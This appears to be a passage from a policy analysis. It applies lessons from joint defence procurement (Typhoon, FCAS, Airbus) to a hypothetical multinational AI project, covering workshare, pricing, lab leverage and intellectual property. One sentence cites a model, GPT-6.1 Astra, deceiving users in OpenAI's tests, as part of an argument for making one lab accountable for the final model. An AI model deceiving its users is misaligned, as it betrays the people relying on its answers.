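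Nobody has isolated the total cost of dividing the work. The National Audit Office attributed £2.2 billion of the £3.5 billion rise in the UK's Typhoon costs to a combination of inefficient joint arrangements, obligations to partners and complex technology. It found these causes too closely linked to put a figure on each. It attributed 22 months of delay to the joint arrangements and another 32 months to the technology, which the rigid workshares made harder to manage.

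In the same auditors' 2001 report, British project managers attributed only £145 million of a £1.3 billion net overrun in joint development programmes to cooperation. (The report gives this as 2%, but the figures work out at 11%.) This is a poor measure of how expensive cooperation was, because an overrun counts only spending above the approved budget. Officials expected working with partners to be expensive and had already included the extra cost in the budgets.

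Matthews and Al-Saadi also cite estimates that strict juste retour raises a programme's cost by 33% to 100%, and that a joint aircraft can cost up to 96% more than a national one. The 96% figure matches the 2001 report's forecast of the Eurofighter's development cost, and it covers every effect of cooperation, not just workshare.

### The root rules

In the 1970s a French official, J.-L. Delpeche, proposed a rule of thumb for joint projects. If one country could develop a weapon at cost C in time T, then n countries together will need

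cost = C × √n, and time = T × ∛n.

When n countries share a project that would cost one country C, each pays C/√n on average, so the total cost rises while the cost per country falls. Suppose one country could complete an AI project in three years for $30 billion (invented figures). With four countries, the cost becomes 30 × 2 = $60 billion and the time 3 × 1.59 = 4.8 years. Each country pays $15 billion on average, half of what it would have paid alone, and waits 21 months longer.

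For a fighter that will serve for decades, this may be a good bargain. But 21 months is a very long time in AI, where a contract target based on ARC-AGI-3 would have lasted only six months. The delay outweighs each state's $15 billion saving if the state values having the model earlier at more than about $0.7 billion a month. A state that wanted the model for national security could easily put a higher value on that.

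The evidence for the rule is weaker than it looks. The National Audit Office found five programmes for which officials had estimated the development cost of both a joint and a national version.

| Programme | Partners | Estimated joint cost (national version = 100) | Square-root rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eurofighter | 4 | 196 | 200 |
| Common New Generation Frigate | 3 | 179 | 173 |
| Tornado | 3 | 161 | 173 |
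| Merlin helicopter | 2 | 143 | 141 |
| TRACER armoured vehicle | 2 | 141 | 141 |

The fit is close, but these figures are forecasts from the time of approval, and nobody built the national versions that would have tested them. Officials who knew the rule may even have used it to make their estimates. Matthews and Al-Saadi note that economists often quote the rule although it has not been empirically validated.

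The cube-root rule for time has even less support. Hartley and Braddon (2014), in *Collaborative projects and the number of partner nations*, found no evidence that development takes longer with more partners, though they admit that poor data made this hard to test. But the National Audit Office, in a survey of British joint programmes, attributed 11 months of an average 28-month delay to cooperation. So cooperation can cause delay even if adding a fourth partner to three adds little to it.

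The rule also counts only states, and disagreements among labs A, B and C could slow the project further. Heuninckx, drawing on experience as a Belgian procurement official, writes in *Collaborative Programs* that aligning the companies in a joint programme can be as hard as aligning the states.

### Which parts of a model different labs could build

Firms in different countries can build the wings and fuselage of the same fighter because engineers can specify where the bolts go, what load they carry and which signals pass through the joint. The joint is a clean interface, meaning that one team can hand over its work and another can check it without knowing how it was done. Only some parts of AI production have clean interfaces.

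| Part of production | What one lab would hand to another | Is the interface clean? |
|---|---|---|
| Computing sites | Chips, power and network links of a stated capacity | Yes |
| Data | Files of known origin and format | Mostly, but their value is clear only after training |
| Pretraining | Nothing usable alone until a base model exists | No |
| Later training | Practice tasks, automatic graders, specialist models | In part |
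| Testing | Access to the model one way, results the other | Yes |
| Serving | Weights and the software to run them | Yes |

Pretraining, the stage in which a model learns general knowledge and skills by predicting large amounts of text and other data, is the hardest part to divide. Each step can change weights throughout the model, so a lab could not be responsible for one group of weights as Leonardo is for the left wing. The choices also depend on one another, and a different mixture of data may call for a different model size or training schedule. If the run becomes unstable, the cause could lie in the data, the code or the chips, so three labs that each controlled one of these would have to investigate every serious problem together.

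Spreading a training run over several places is easier than spreading it over several labs. In 2024 Belfield warned that a cluster split between data centres would be less efficient, more expensive and harder to secure, and cited an experiment in which a small model took 1.7 to 2.3 times as long to train. Splitting a run is difficult because chips normally exchange their results after every step, which requires very fast connections.

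Later work has reduced this problem. Google trained Gemini 2.5, released in 2025, across several data centres. In January 2025 researchers at Google DeepMind described Streaming DiLoCo, a method in which each site trains its own copy of the model and exchanges updates only occasionally. On models with up to a few billion weights, far smaller than frontier models, it needed about a hundredth of the usual network capacity to reach similar quality. The four states could therefore each host part of a training run. But all the sites would still train the same model with the same code, so labs A, B and C would have to agree on a single design.

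Later training is easier to divide. Much of it is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and training makes the successful kinds of attempts more likely. Different labs can write the tasks and graders, and different sites can produce the attempts. In May 2025 the start-up Prime Intellect released INTELLECT-2, a model with 32 billion weights, which it had trained on attempts produced by outsiders' computers around the world. Each computer needed a copy of the current weights, and the company had to check that contributors had actually run the model. Rival labs could divide the work this way only if they were willing to share the weights with one another.

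Labs A, B and C could also each train a specialist version of one base model, then use the specialists' output to train a single general model. The Chinese lab DeepSeek used this method for V3.2, released in late 2025, with specialists in fields such as mathematics and programming. If the combined model then deceived its users, as GPT-6.1 Astra did in OpenAI's tests, each lab could blame the others' contributions, and there might be no way to tell which was at fault. A contract that divides later training should therefore make one lab responsible for the final model.

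Testing can be fully separate from training, and a separate tester has less reason to overlook faults. Repairs can still bring back Marconi's problem, because a tester that finds a fault has to return the model to the lab that trained it. Serving (running the finished model for users) is also easy to divide, because the agency can measure speed, availability and cost at every site.

### Four ways to organise the labs

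A contract that gives each lab an equal part of everything would repeat the mistakes of an anti-tank warhead programme that the United States, France, Germany and the UK began in the 1980s. The consortium had one company from each country and no lead contractor, mainly to avoid paying a lead contractor's overheads on everyone's work. According to D'Agostino (1996), in *Transatlantic Cooperative Weapons Development*, the companies chose tasks that would make them more competitive. Diehl, a German ammunition maker, took on the flight computer and had to develop the skills for it at the programme's expense. All four companies worked on the seeker, the part that finds the target, and sharing the work made the seeker harder to fit together.

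The warhead fell more than six years behind, and in 1991 the US Army chose a rival American weapon. Flight tests later showed that the warhead worked. The people D'Agostino interviewed agreed that the lack of a lead contractor had contributed to the delays. This evidence comes from one failed programme and from the hindsight of people who had worked on it, but an AI project would face the same danger in a faster market.

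**One lead lab with subcontractors.** If the labs followed the Joint Strike Fighter program, lab A would take Lockheed Martin's role and train the model, while B and C supplied data, practice tasks and tests. This arrangement suits pretraining because one lab makes all the connected decisions and is responsible if they are wrong. Its main weakness is that B and C can already train frontier models. They would have little reason to give a competitor their best work, and the states would be paying two of the world's strongest labs for tasks that weaker firms could do. The project would also depend on a single lab's training run.

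Researchers from all three labs could work as one team on a single large training run. This would pool the most talent and put the whole budget behind one model, so it could achieve the most if the team works well. D'Agostino's interviewees thought their own programme would have gone better if the governments' decision-makers had worked in one office, where they could have settled disputes informally.

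The Typhoon is a less encouraging example. Its partner firms set up five joint teams to align the design of its systems and share knowledge. Matthews and Al-Saadi report that the consortium company gave these teams too little authority, and that the interests of each team's host country interfered with its work. A company created for a single project can also be weak. The National Audit Office blamed a 19-month delay to a British, French and Italian naval missile system on such a company, which had no commercial purpose of its own. Researchers on a joint AI team would expect to return to competing labs, so they would have good reason to hold back their best ideas. There would also be a risk of know-how leaking between the labs.

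With **parallel runs**, each lab trains its own model and the agency continues with the best. The Joint Strike Fighter program began this way, with Boeing and Lockheed Martin each building and flying demonstrators before the US government chose Lockheed Martin in 2001. The labs don't have to agree on how their work fits together, and each can keep its methods secret. Parallel runs also raise the chance of getting an acceptable model. Suppose each run has a 60% chance of producing one. If the runs were independent, the chance that at least one of three succeeds would be 1 − 0.4³ = 93.6%. The true figure would be lower, because frontier labs use similar methods and would tend to fail in similar ways.

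Funding competing labs means paying for duplicate work. With the invented stages of $10 billion, $20 billion and $30 billion, the agency could fund three labs equally in the first stage, two in the second and one in the third. The winner would receive 3.3 + 10 + 30 = $43.3 billion, and the other $16.7 billion would go to the labs that were eliminated. If building the best model takes the full $60 billion, this arrangement will not produce it.

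The agency may also choose badly. In the warhead programme, the US Army chose between whole teams, partly on price, and the best-qualified German and British companies were on losing teams. An AI agency would have to judge the labs by smaller, earlier models, which may be a poor guide to the final run. It could reduce this risk by letting the winner hire specialist help from the losing labs, although those labs might refuse.

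The labs could divide the work by function, with one training the model, another testing it and a third serving it. The interfaces between these functions are clean, but the lab that trains the model would in effect be the lead contractor. Testing by a rival is also a problem. A rival has the skill to find faults, but it has a commercial incentive to find too many, and it would learn a great deal about its competitor's model. A government institute would be a better tester where it has the expertise.

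The labs could instead specialise by product, with one developing a model for cyber defence, another for scientific research and so on. Heuninckx (2008), in *A Primer to Collaborative Defence Procurement in Europe*, describes a similar arrangement in which each country develops one weapon in a family and buys the rest from its partners. By then, this had succeeded only for missiles. Specialising would probably be hard for AI labs too, because the same general model can do most of these jobs, and each lab would end up pretraining its own.

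For three labs of similar strength, parallel runs are the most workable of the four options, with independent bodies to test the models and separate companies to host them. Parallel runs waste money, but they don't require rivals to build one model together. A lead contractor makes more sense if one lab is clearly ahead, and a joint team makes more sense if a single run becomes too expensive for any lab to repeat.

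### What the states receive

In the Typhoon programme, dividing the work among states was nearly the same as dividing it among firms, because each state had its own aircraft makers. Frontier labs are concentrated in far fewer countries. Suppose that the four states in the invented example pay $24 billion, $18 billion, $12 billion and $6 billion, and that labs A and B are in the first state and C is in the second. Strict juste retour would require $18 billion of work to go to the third and fourth states, which have no frontier lab. If that work were part of the training itself, an inexperienced firm would be given a difficult job, as happened with Diehl.

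Computing sites are a better way to give each country a share of the work. A country with cheap electricity could host part of the training run, and every country could host copies of the finished model. These national serving centres would be the closest equivalent to the Typhoon's four assembly lines, but much less wasteful, because copying a model costs almost nothing and users in each country need computers to run it on anyway. Belfield similarly suggests that licensed bodies in each member country could hold the weights and offer access, provided their security is good enough.

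The agency would need to decide whether to count imported parts and the work of foreign-owned firms as national work. If chips make up 60% of a data centre's cost (an invented figure) and come from abroad, $18 billion of data centres would bring local builders and power companies only $7.2 billion. The Typhoon's accounts leave out cheap fittings and raw materials, but chips are too expensive to leave out. General Dynamics is American, yet its work on the Typhoon counts as British because it bought a firm based in the UK. By that standard, Google DeepMind's work in London would count as British although its parent company is American, and any lab could raise a country's share by opening an office there.

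OCCAR, a European agency that manages joint arms programmes, uses a looser rule, balancing work against cost over several programmes and years. Its founding treaty calls for action only if a country's work in one programme falls below 66% of what it pays. Under this rule, a state that contributed $12 billion to the AI project could receive as little as $7.9 billion of work from it. The state would have to make up the rest in later programmes, which a one-off AI contract would not provide.

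States sometimes pay into a joint project for influence rather than a proportionate share of the work. When the UK and the United States planned the TRACER armoured vehicle, the UK paid half of the early costs to have an equal say, although it wanted 316 vehicles and the Americans wanted at least 1,000. A state without a frontier lab might likewise join the AI project for a vote on how the model is used, or for guaranteed access to it. If so, the labs could divide the training by skill, and the agency would not need national quotas for that work.

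## Setting the price when the labs have other customers

After dividing the work, the agency has to agree on a price with each lab. A government that wants a fighter from its own industry usually can't compare offers, because there is only one possible seller. That seller also has very few other buyers.

### Bargaining with few buyers

When a market has only one buyer (a monopsony) and only one seller (a monopoly), competition cannot set the price. The seller has a minimum price, below which it would do better to refuse the work, and the buyer has a maximum, above which it would do better to go without. The price can end up anywhere between the two, depending on how much each side would suffer if the talks failed.

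*UK Defence Acquisition Process for NEC* (Kebede, Maytorena and colleagues, 2009) traces the British defence ministry's attempts to escape this position. In the 1980s the government privatised its main defence companies, and the ministry's head of procurement, Peter Levene, made them compete for contracts. The industry then consolidated, and the ministry again faced suppliers with few or no domestic rivals. Its advantage over an ordinary customer was that it could also regulate the companies.

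The UK negotiates Typhoon prices with its own industry, without competition. According to the National Audit Office, longstanding agreements let the firms recover agreed overheads, which are shared costs such as buildings and management. The firms spread these costs over all their defence work, so a customer's bill can rise when other work disappears. In 2010 the government decided to retire the Harrier early and halve the Tornado fleet, which left the firms with less work. The ministry forecast that, without changes, industry's hourly labour charge would rise 19% by 2014, and much of the increase would have fallen on the Typhoon.

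The ministry had reason to put up with this. It expected to fly the Typhoon for another 20 years, and in 2011 it had not yet signed contracts for 84% of its forecast support costs. It would have to buy much of that support from the firms that built the aircraft. Economists call this the hold-up problem. Once one side has invested in something that is useful only with a particular partner, the partner can demand better terms.

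The firms depend on the governments too. The four states signed for their first batch of Typhoons in September 1998 and for their second in December 2004, so a firm that lost an order could wait years for another. Firms also need government consent to sell abroad. Since each side can do the other serious harm, they settle on a price based on the supplier's costs, but Matthews and Al-Saadi cite an estimate that Typhoon contracts can take up to two years to finalise.

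### How much $60 billion means to a lab

Frontier labs depend far less on governments. OpenAI's revenue rose nearly 50% in the third quarter of 2026, to $10 billion (The Information, *OpenAI Revenue Jumps to $10 Billion in Third Quarter*), and by the end of November its annualized revenue was about $50 billion (EconoTimes, 2026, *OpenAI’s Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November*). Anthropic took in $17 billion in the third quarter (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*). Google DeepMind belongs to Alphabet, whose revenue, mostly from advertising, had already passed $100 billion in the third quarter of 2025.

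Computing takes much of this money. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a commentary on Anthropic's filing to sell shares to the public, puts the company's commitments to buy computing at roughly $800 billion. OpenAI's costs in 2025 were $34 billion, and close to half went to Microsoft, its largest supplier of computing, according to *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, a capefearadvisors newsletter that relies on leaked accounts. Alphabet's capital spending, most of it on servers and data centres, was about $24 billion in the third quarter of 2025.

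Government AI contracts have been tiny by comparison. Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the US Defense Department in July 2025, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic took about 26 hours to earn that much from all its customers. Under the invented contract, if the agency splits its $60 billion equally, each lab receives $20 billion over three years, or about $6.7 billion a year.

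| Company | Recent revenue, as a yearly rate | $6.7 billion as a share of it |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | About $50 billion (November 2026) | 13% |
| Anthropic | $68 billion (third quarter of 2026) | 10% |
| Alphabet | About $400 billion (third quarter of 2025) | Under 2% |

A lab would notice this income but could live without it, whereas the four partner states placed more than three-quarters of all Typhoon orders.

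Investors also offer the labs money on easier terms. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), dated 17 November, describes a plan to sell about 801 million shares at $70 to $78 each. The sale would raise $56 billion to $63 billion before fees, about as much as the agency would pay all three labs together. The new shareholders would have little control, because a company owned by the founders would hold 50.1% of the general vote and a separate trust would choose most of the board. An agency that wants stage gates, inspections and ownership of the results is asking for much more in return.

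The labs' losses give the agency some leverage, because guaranteed public income is worth more to a lab that is short of cash. Dina (2026) reports in *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* that OpenAI is still far from profitable. Its quarterly performance was nearly 20% below its own projections. Anthropic returned to an operating loss in the third quarter but was not short of cash. Mowshowitz puts its reserves at $131 billion in October.

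### What a lab gives up

A Typhoon assembly line has few other uses between orders, so its owner gives up little by accepting a new order. A lab that moves chips to a public project can't use them to serve paying customers or train its next commercial model, so it loses the profit they would have earned. Economists call this an opportunity cost.

Moving researchers may be even more expensive. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's filing as a plan to use AI to build better AI, with a warning that the company will lose to its rivals if the plan fails. On that view, a lab that lends its best people to the agency for a year risks falling behind for good, and no payment based on estimated lost sales would cover the damage. The risk is smaller if all three labs lend a similar share of their staff, or if the researchers learn things on the public project that they can use when they return.

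The British rule on overheads would be dangerous in this market because the agency's bill would rise when commercial demand fell. Suppose lab B's data centres cost $40 billion a year to run, and the agency uses 10% of the capacity while commercial customers use the rest (invented figures). The agency pays $4 billion. If commercial use then halves, the agency accounts for about 18% of the remaining use, and its bill rises to $7.3 billion although it has ordered nothing more. If a lab has commitments as large as Anthropic's, a fall in demand could leave taxpayers paying for idle chips.

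An agency can avoid this by paying the market rate for each hour of computing. The British ministry has no market rate for building a Typhoon, but many companies rent out chips and sell access to models, so an agency can check what other customers pay. The researchers' work on a new model has no market price, so the agency cannot protect itself this way when paying for that work.

### When the companies pay to take part

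Labs sometimes contribute to public projects at their own expense. The Genesis Mission is a US Department of Energy programme whose aims include building a national AI platform. Its consortium, set up in February 2026, brings companies and public bodies together in working groups. In October, 11 partners committed $2.4 billion of AI tools and computing credits (Wilkinson, 2026, *Tech sector pours $2.4B in AI tools, compute credits*). Nvidia pledged $1 billion, AMD $500 million and OpenAI $200 million. Anthropic and Google also contributed.

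These contributions are weaker evidence than they first appear against the idea that labs need compensation for the burden of public work. They are small for the companies that made them. OpenAI's pledge equals less than two days of its third-quarter revenue. Credits also probably cost a supplier less than their stated value, especially if it has spare capacity, and they introduce scientists to its products. Nvidia and AMD, which sell chips, supplied more than 60% of the total.

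The consortium also asks for little that a lab would hate to give, since a lab can supply tools without handing over its next model or assigning its best researchers to a joint team. Genesis is good evidence that governments can get access to existing AI cheaply, but it is weak evidence about the price of joint development.

### When a lab refuses the customer's terms

The dispute between Anthropic and the Defense Department began over what the military could do with Anthropic's Claude models. The company wanted assurances that nobody would use them for fully autonomous weapons or mass domestic surveillance, while the department wanted to use them for all lawful purposes. Months of negotiation failed, and in February 2026 President Trump and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly accused the company of endangering national security.

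Hegseth designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two laws. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) dates the designation to March and describes it as unprecedented. Trump ordered a government-wide ban, and Hegseth barred military contractors from doing any business with the company. Anthropic kept its restrictions and sued. It argued that AI was not yet reliable enough for autonomous weapons and that domestic surveillance violated fundamental rights.

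Courts have ruled differently on the two designations. In August Rita Lin, a federal judge in San Francisco, struck one down as "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). She also blocked Trump's ban and Hegseth's order to contractors. On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation, two to one. That ruling lets the department remove Claude from its systems and bar it from defence work (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*).

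The majority in Washington thought the department could reasonably fear that Anthropic would alter Claude to stop it from doing work the contract allowed. In October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case (Constantin 2026, *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*). The court had not ruled on the request by 20 November, when Morse (2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*) judged a rehearing likely.

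The department had little hold over Anthropic as a customer, because the company could easily afford to lose $200 million. It did far more damage by using its government powers. Anthropic says the designation cost it billions of dollars in lost business, at least ten times the value of the contract, yet the company still did not give way. Kebede and colleagues found the same combination of buying and regulating in Britain, but in the American case the courts struck down part of what the government did.

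The department could also do without Anthropic. Fortune (2026) reported that by June the department had moved at least two-thirds of its AI work to other models and said it would no longer rely on one provider. An air force could not replace two-thirds of its fighters in four months. An agency that only uses finished models is therefore much less exposed to hold-up than one that has paid a lab to develop a new model and needs that lab to complete it.

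The dispute is a reason for the four states in the example to settle permitted uses before discussing money. The contract should list the uses each lab refuses to support and name someone to decide unclear cases. If the agency leaves this open, a lab that has seen a government punish a supplier will charge more to cover the risk. The states would also have unequal power in such a dispute, since only a lab's home government could easily threaten the lab's other business.

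### Aerospace firms with civilian customers

Aircraft programmes have worked with suppliers that also had civil customers. Rolls-Royce's work was about half civil and half military, and defence accounts for only about 60% of the work across the Typhoon's supply base, according to figures that Matthews and Al-Saadi cite. A company with other customers can therefore take part in a joint defence contract, and those customers can even make the contract more attractive, because engineers carry techniques between military and civil products. But the proportion of defence work matters more than whether a supplier has other customers, because a company that gets half its work from defence cannot treat a government as Anthropic treated the Defense Department.

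Airbus's customers were airlines, which counts against the view that consortia need a government buyer. Governments helped with finance and purchase commitments, as Tan and colleagues note, but the aircraft had to sell on a commercial market.

From 1970 until 2001 Airbus was a partnership under French law, and its members shared its profits and losses in proportion to their stakes. After British Aerospace joined in 1979, the French and German partners each held 37.9%, British Aerospace 20% and CASA of Spain 4.2%. Each partner built its sections of the aircraft and sold them at a negotiated price to the partnership, which sold the finished airliner.

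Suppose the partnership loses $4 million on an airliner (the sums are invented). A partner with a 20% stake bears $0.8 million of the loss. If it built the wings for $3 million less than the negotiated price, it keeps that saving and comes out $2.2 million ahead. This arrangement rewarded each partner for cutting its own costs and let it hide those costs from the others. It also made it hard to know what a whole Airbus cost to build, which was one reason the partners later merged their Airbus operations into a single company.

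The Airbus partners did not compete with one another in large airliners. British Aerospace made a regional jet and the French partner helped to make turboprops, but these were smaller than the Airbus models of the time. Labs A, B and C, by contrast, would each sell their own model to the same customers as the joint model. To copy Airbus fully, they would have to stop selling their own frontier models, which none of them would do for $6.7 billion a year. They could still copy its method of payment, with an agreed price for each lab's work and a share of any later sales.

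### Paying with something other than money

Governments control some things that labs cannot easily buy. In a proposal for Forethought, MacAskill suggests that governments could promise to buy very large numbers of chips in future, which would give Nvidia and the chipmaker TSMC more confidence to expand. Governments could also commission power plants, waive environmental restrictions and ease planning rules for data centres. He expects the largest training run to cost $1 trillion by the end of the decade if present trends continue. At that scale, an agency with $60 billion might contribute more by securing electricity than by paying for chips.

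Social Europe's *Why Europe Needs Its Own AI Infrastructure* (2025), by the economist Diane Coyle, adds tax advantages, purchasing commitments and access to government data. Coyle wants European states to use these to build an alternative to American companies, and would keep some of the data from American firms. A state cannot give both a local challenger and an American frontier lab exclusive access to the same data, so it would have to choose which to support.

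Legal permission to train could be worth more to a lab than any of this. If member states banned frontier training for AI research outside the project, as MacAskill proposes, only a lab with the contract could continue. The ban would also weaken that lab's position in the price talks, since it could no longer threaten to use its chips for its own frontier model. But the labs could challenge the ban in court, as Anthropic challenged its designation.

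The right to sell the result is the most natural payment for a company with commercial customers. In MacAskill's draft, the project owns the models, but it may give one or more private companies the intellectual property and the right to commercialise it. That decision needs two-thirds of the votes, and his summary of the proposal also requires agreement from two-thirds of the founding members. The United States would hold 52% of the votes, so it could not grant the rights alone.

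A lab negotiating its contract could not count on winning such a vote years later. If the rights would be worth $10 billion to lab A, but it sees a 40% chance of getting them, it would value them at about $4 billion when it signs (invented figures). The states would do better to decide on the rights at the start, with safety conditions, because a lab would lower its price more in return for a firm promise. Exclusive rights would be worth most to the lab that received them, but the other two labs would then be helping to create a competitor's product.

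MacAskill's draft also lets companies buy non-voting equity in the project. A lab could take part of its payment as equity. Its share of the profits would give it a reason to want the joint model to succeed, and the states would still make the decisions.

### A minimum price for lab A

The least that lab A should accept depends on what the project costs it, what it gives up and what it gains besides the fee:

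minimum price = direct cost + profit forgone − other benefits.

All the figures that follow are invented. Lab A expects to spend $20 billion on chips, electricity and staff for the project. Of this, $12 billion pays for resources it would otherwise have used to earn $18 billion from its customers, so it forgoes a profit of $6 billion. In return, it gets $5 billion worth of public computing for its own use and know-how worth $3 billion that it can reuse. Its minimum price, in billions of dollars, is

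20 + 6 − (5 + 3) = 18.

At $18 billion, lab A is exactly as well off as it would be without the contract. If the agency splits its budget equally and offers $20 billion, the lab gains $2 billion.

| Change to the terms | Minimum price |
|---|---|
| None | $18 billion |
| Lab A may not reuse the know-how | $21 billion |
| A training ban cuts the profit forgone to $1 billion | $13 billion |
| Lab A has a 40% chance of commercial rights worth $10 billion | $14 billion |
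| Lab A is certain to get those rights | $8 billion |

The agency can audit the direct cost, but it will struggle to check the profit forgone, which lab A has an incentive to exaggerate. Published accounts are little help. *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company's filing showed a net loss of $80.7 billion, but Mowshowitz explains that the loss came from revaluing notes as the share price rose, and that cash flow in the first half of the year was positive.

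Competition is a better check on price than an audit, and the agency can use it in a way the UK cannot with the Typhoon. Suppose the minimum prices of labs A, B and C are $18 billion, $21 billion and $15 billion. If the agency needs only two labs, A cannot ask for much more than $21 billion, because the agency would turn to B. If the agency has announced that it needs all three, it can no longer make that threat. The minimum prices add up to $54 billion, and each lab can hold out for the remaining $6 billion.

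Parallel runs would help the agency negotiate at first, because it could credibly threaten to drop a lab. But only one lab would remain for the third stage, on which the agency plans to spend $30 billion, and the agency would then have no other bidder. It should therefore agree with all three labs on the price of that stage, or a formula for it, before it eliminates any of them.

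## Keeping each lab's secrets from its partners

Lab A's minimum price of $18 billion depends on labs B and C not learning its methods. If the contract forces lab A to reveal them, its minimum price rises, and at some point it will refuse to join.

Defence contracts handle this problem by separating background knowledge from programme results. Background knowledge is the know-how and rights a firm had before the joint programme began. Programme results are the know-how, designs or models the firms produce under the joint contract. Firms usually keep their background knowledge and give the customer limited rights to use it, while the customer gets much wider rights to the results it paid for.

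### Who owns what in a defence contract

The European Defence Agency's *Draft Model Contract* is a published example of such rules. The agency wrote it for a study of soldiers' equipment that eight states supported, so the stakes were far lower than in a fighter programme. In its version for jointly funded research, whoever produces a result owns it, and background knowledge never changes hands. The states receive rights of use instead:

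| Use by the states | Programme results | Background knowledge needed to use the results |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation | Free | Free |
| Inviting bids for further work | Free | Free |
| Defence and security | Free | On fair and reasonable terms |
| Other government purposes | On fair and reasonable terms | On fair and reasonable terms |

A state that has made a fair offer for background knowledge can start using it for defence three months after giving notice, even if the firm is still negotiating the price. A state may also pass the knowledge to another company if it gives the owner 35 days' notice and makes the recipient sign a confidentiality agreement. The owner can object, but the state makes the final decision. A frontier lab would probably reject this clause because the other company could be a direct competitor.

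The model contract leaves the partner firms to settle their obligations to one another in a separate consortium agreement, which the agency may ask to see. By contrast, a firm working for the European Space Agency (ESA) must license its background knowledge to another contractor that needs it for an ESA project, although it may charge the market rate, according to ESA's *What is Background Intellectual Property?* Lab A would have trouble naming a market rate for a training method, since it would not normally sell one to lab B.

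The founding treaty of OCCAR, the European arms agency, leaves standard contract terms to its board of member states but settles who owns physical property (UK Government, *Convention on the Establishment of the Organisation for Joint Armament Cooperation*, 2007). The states that paid for prototypes, tooling and test equipment own them and share their use. A model's weights resemble a prototype because the states paid for them and can use them directly, but they also resemble a design because they contain the effects of a lab's private methods. The AI contract should therefore settle ownership of the weights separately from ownership of the methods.

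Drawing the line between background knowledge and results is harder for AI than for aircraft. The European Defence Agency defines background as anything that a firm did not produce under the contract, including work it does elsewhere while the contract is running. If a researcher at lab A has an idea while working on the public project but first tests it on the lab's commercial chips, the lab could call the method background and charge the states for it. An agency could instead claim every idea that project staff have during the contract, but lab A would then assign its less inventive researchers to the project.

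Lists of what each partner already knew can help prevent disputes over which knowledge came from the project. Fusion for Energy (F4E), which manages the European Union's contribution to the ITER fusion reactor, has contractors declare their background knowledge when they sign. When the contract ends, F4E compares this declaration with the list of results. An aircraft firm can declare a flight-control program by name without revealing how it works. But if lab A's secret is that one kind of data should come last in training, even a short description reveals most of it.

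### The collapse of Europe's joint fighter

French President Emmanuel Macron and German Chancellor Angela Merkel launched the Future Combat Air System (FCAS) in 2017, and Spain joined in 2019. The project was to cost about €100 billion. It centred on a new fighter to replace France's Rafale and the Eurofighters of Germany and Spain. Drones would support the fighter, and a secure network called the "combat cloud" would link them. Dassault, the French maker of the Rafale, led the work on the fighter. Airbus represented Germany and Spain.

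Sharing background knowledge was a problem early on. In March 2021 Eric Trappier, the head of Dassault, asked French senators what would protect his company from competitors if it handed over its know-how and the programme ended two years later. The firms still signed a €3.2 billion contract for design work in December 2022.

The arguments about control continued. Under juste retour, each country was entitled to a third of the work, and Airbus was the main subcontractor in both Germany and Spain. SLDinfo's *How to Manage the New Fighter Project* reports Dassault's complaint that this arrangement forced it to negotiate constantly with Airbus over which supplier should do each job. Dassault wanted to choose the suppliers itself, while Friedrich Merz, who became German chancellor in 2025, wanted to keep juste retour.

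The conflict reached a crisis in the summer of 2025, when Dassault pushed for more control, according to AFP's *Firms to sign partnership for new fighter jet in Berlin Thursday* (2026). By March 2026 the dispute had stalled work on the fighter. Tran (2026), in *Coalition of the Unwilling*, quotes Trappier's warning that the project was "dead" if Airbus would not work with Dassault. France and Germany each appointed a mediator that month, but the mediators could not find a solution, and Trappier continued to oppose joint management.

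On 8 June officials announced that Macron and Merz had agreed to abandon the fighter. AFP's *France, Germany abandon joint fighter jet project* (2026) reports that both governments blamed the companies. Work on the combat cloud was to continue.

France and Germany also wanted different aircraft. France needed a fighter that could carry nuclear weapons and land on an aircraft carrier, and Merz said Germany needed neither ability. The Jerusalem Post's *Germany and France drop joint fighter jet project* lists these differences alongside the disputes over control and access to intellectual property. A carrier aircraft needs stronger landing gear and must stay within the limits of the ship's catapults and lifts, so Germany would have paid for design compromises that its air force didn't need.

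The timing suggests that industrial rivalry was the immediate cause. France's requirements had been known from the start and had not prevented the 2022 contract, whereas the final breakdown followed Dassault's push for control. However, governments were partly responsible for the failure, so they have an obvious reason to blame the companies. The combat cloud's survival does little to show which cause mattered more, since Dassault and Airbus were not fighting to lead it and France's carrier mattered less to its design.

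The two causes probably reinforced each other. Whoever led the design would have had the most say over which country's needs came first, so the different requirements made control of the design more valuable. Those differences also gave Merz less reason to make concessions to save the fighter.

Secrecy alone seems an unlikely cause, because the rival British, Italian and Japanese programme has survived a similar quarrel. In January 2026 Italy's defence minister, Guido Crosetto, told Defense News (2026) that British reluctance to share advanced technology was "madness", but the three countries signed their first joint development contracts a few months later. Their companies own the joint venture equally, so none had to accept a competitor as its leader.

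Dassault and Airbus were soon in a second dispute, over the Eurodrone, a surveillance drone that France, Germany, Italy and Spain are developing for about €7 billion. Hepher, Siebold and Loeve trace the dispute to France's decision to shelve its purchases, which threatened Dassault's share of the work (*Dassault, Airbus in new Eurodrone row after fighter collapse, sources say*). On 1 July Trappier told a French Senate committee that "Airbus told us to get out" (Reuters, *Dassault confirms fresh rift with Airbus over Eurodrone*). By November Dassault had begun arbitration for compensation (La Lettre, *Eurodrone*, 2026).

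Dassault was responsible for the Eurodrone's flight control and mission communications, so its departure in a dispute over workshare raises the question of what the remaining partners may use. An AI contract needs to settle this in advance. If lab B leaves halfway through, the agency should keep the right to run and repair what lab B has delivered, but labs A and C should not receive lab B's methods.

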